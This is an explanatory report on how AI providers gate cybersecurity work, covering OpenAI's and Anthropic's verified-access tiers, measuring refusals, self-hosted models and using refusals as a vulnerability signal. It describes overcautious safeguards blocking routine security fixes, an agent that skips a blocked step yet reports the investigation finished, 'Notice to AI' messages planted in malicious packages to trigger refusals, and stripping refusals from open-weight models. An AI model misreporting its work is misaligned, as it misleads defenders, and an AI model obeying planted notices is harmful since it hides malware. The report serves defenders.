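More accurate classifiers could also reduce false blocks without weakening protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Even with that reduction, a team that was blocked often before could still have many requests blocked.

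### OpenAI's trusted access

Providers have responded mainly by verifying who their users are. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives approved defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares the levels of access on related requests. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, accepted the request to run it.

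In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Blue is meant for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red adds advanced security testing and controlled vulnerability research. The table shows the terms OpenAI listed at the end of November.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
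|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
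| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The main weakness for defenders is that Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general models (third row), so an incident responder who has it must choose between a stronger model and a more permissive one. Red approval would solve this, but individuals can't apply for it.

To get access, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak and the user has to select it. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue users after discovering a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

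### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In mid-2026, Anthropic offered verified professionals a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October, it has offered three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection and vulnerability checks | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
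| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Unlike OpenAI's Blue tier, even Defense Access includes the company's strongest model, Mythos 5.2. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

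Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can present a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted document or client reference from a recent job.

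To make stolen accounts less useful, Anthropic also requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Teams that rely on an automated assistant risk losing access if they don't change their set-up before then.

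Anthropic's list of benign uses is not fully consistent with the programme's terms. The list includes reverse engineering of malware, but the terms list malware analysis and incident response as work for Defense Access. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need the programme to review code, fix known problems or sort alerts. A SOC might reasonably conclude that using the model to investigate a serious intrusion is allowed in principle but may not work reliably without approval.

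techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gives a product engineer's view of the process. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over identification and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no certainty of approval.

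The current terms resolve only part of this complaint. The target review time for Defense Access is now two days, and organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. But two days is still too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread over a weekend. A team that might need verified access should apply before an incident.

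### What verification doesn't solve

Checking who holds an account doesn't show that they have permission to attack a particular system. In OpenAI's live-website example, the request contained only a domain name and didn't show who owned the site. An approved tester could also mistype an address, exceed the agreed scope or lie. Providers therefore also rely on promises, monitoring and the threat of withdrawing access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could keep an agent off other systems, but it doesn't help if the user gives a false scope.

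Firms that protect other organisations face extra restrictions. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm can use its access to serve clients, and aims to decide in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI allows work on systems that a user is explicitly authorised to test, but firms can't extend Daybreak to their customers or build it into products for them. Small organisations, which often depend on an outside firm for incident response, may therefore get no direct benefit from either programme.

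Both companies warn that approved users will still encounter some blocks. Approval also doesn't make the answers more accurate. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used verified access to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to have the models write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the application behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult flaws, so the models may do better on routine patching, but the results show that a permissive model's answers still need careful review.

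### Keeping a model on the organisation's own machines

After its investigation, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model tested and ready before an incident. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security vendors are moving towards products that use several models, including open-weight ones they run themselves, because of refusals.

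A self-hosted model avoids the provider's classifiers and the need to wait for approval. The provider also can't withdraw it during an incident, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. However, the team has to buy or rent suitable hardware and maintain the model and its software. Hugging Face had an unusual advantage because working with open-weight models is its business. A small SOC that has never run a large model would struggle to set one up during an attack.

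A self-hosted model can still refuse requests, because its developers may have trained it to. In the student competition, Llama, an open-weight model, refused 6.6% of requests. Some people modify open-weight models to remove refusals. This makes the models more useful for defensive work but also removes a safeguard against misuse by employees or intruders, so the team needs strict controls on who can use them. An agent built on a self-hosted model needs the same limits on its actions as any other agent.

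Attackers can also cause refusals deliberately, as with the malicious software packages that Socket found. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* cites Cloudflare tests in which "Notice to AI" messages, together with malicious code buried in large bundles, reduced detection accuracy to as low as 12%. The large bundles probably account for some of that drop, because even a model that didn't refuse could miss a little malicious code among so much other text. Self-hosted models may be just as vulnerable as hosted ones to text meant to cause refusals.

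### Measuring refusals before an incident

A team can measure how often its tools refuse by running them on its own closed cases. The test needs to include real attack commands, scripts and malware reports, with passwords and confidential data removed. Short questions about log analysis would probably not have revealed the problem Hugging Face encountered.

The test also has to use the exact set-up the team will rely on. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* describes a comparison by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which one model refused a task because it had no credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Booz Allen concluded that a refusal in one configuration doesn't predict behaviour in another. Even an approved team in OpenAI's programme could test the wrong configuration by forgetting to turn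 Daybreak on.

Counting only outright refusals would miss some failures. A provider may switch the request to a weaker model, or the model may replace a specific answer with general advice. An agent may skip the blocked step and still report that it finished the investigation. Campbell and colleagues warn that such a silent failure could leave a system exposed. The application should mark any blocked item as unreviewed and pass it to a person, so nobody mistakes a refusal for a finding that the item is harmless.

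The test has to be fairly large, because a low refusal rate can still disrupt a long investigation. Suppose a team divides 17,000 logged actions into 170 requests, and each request has an independent 2% chance of being blocked. The chance of completing all 170 without a block is 0.98¹⁷⁰, or about 3%. A test of 100 requests with no blocks would not rule out a 2% rate, because at that rate about 13% of such tests would have no blocks. Blocks are likely to cluster around the most suspicious material, so the test should include plenty of it.

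Teams should repeat the test whenever the model, the provider's safeguards or their own access tier changes. They can use the same cases to test the self-hosted fallback for both refusals and answer quality, because a fallback that never refuses would still be a poor replacement if it missed half of the attacker's actions.

### Refusals as a sign of vulnerable code

A refusal may sometimes be useful in itself. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike presents what it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery, the idea that guardrails intended to stop a model from helping attackers can also reveal problems for defenders to investigate. CrowdStrike sells products for the same market.

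If a model reviews a hundred functions and its safeguards block the answer for only one, the model may have detected an exploitable flaw there. An analyst could then examine that function by hand or with another tool.

The signal's usefulness depends on how often the safeguards also block reviews of sound code. Suppose 1% of functions are vulnerable, and the safeguards block 30% of reviews of vulnerable functions and 3% of reviews of sound ones. About 9% of the blocked functions would be vulnerable. That is nine times the overall rate, which would help a team decide where to look first, but 91% of the blocked functions would be sound, and 70% of the vulnerable ones would not be blocked.

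Something other than a flaw might also cause a block, such as a comment containing the word "exploit" or a test that includes attack code. A team can check for this by giving the model vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, with the same comments and names in both. If the safeguards block both versions equally often, a block is not evidence of a flaw.

Provider policies also limit the method. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block all searches for flaws in compiled programs, so a block on such a request is no evidence of a flaw in that program. The signal may also change whenever a provider adjusts its classifiers. If refusals do point to real flaws, attackers can submit the same open-source code and learn where to look.
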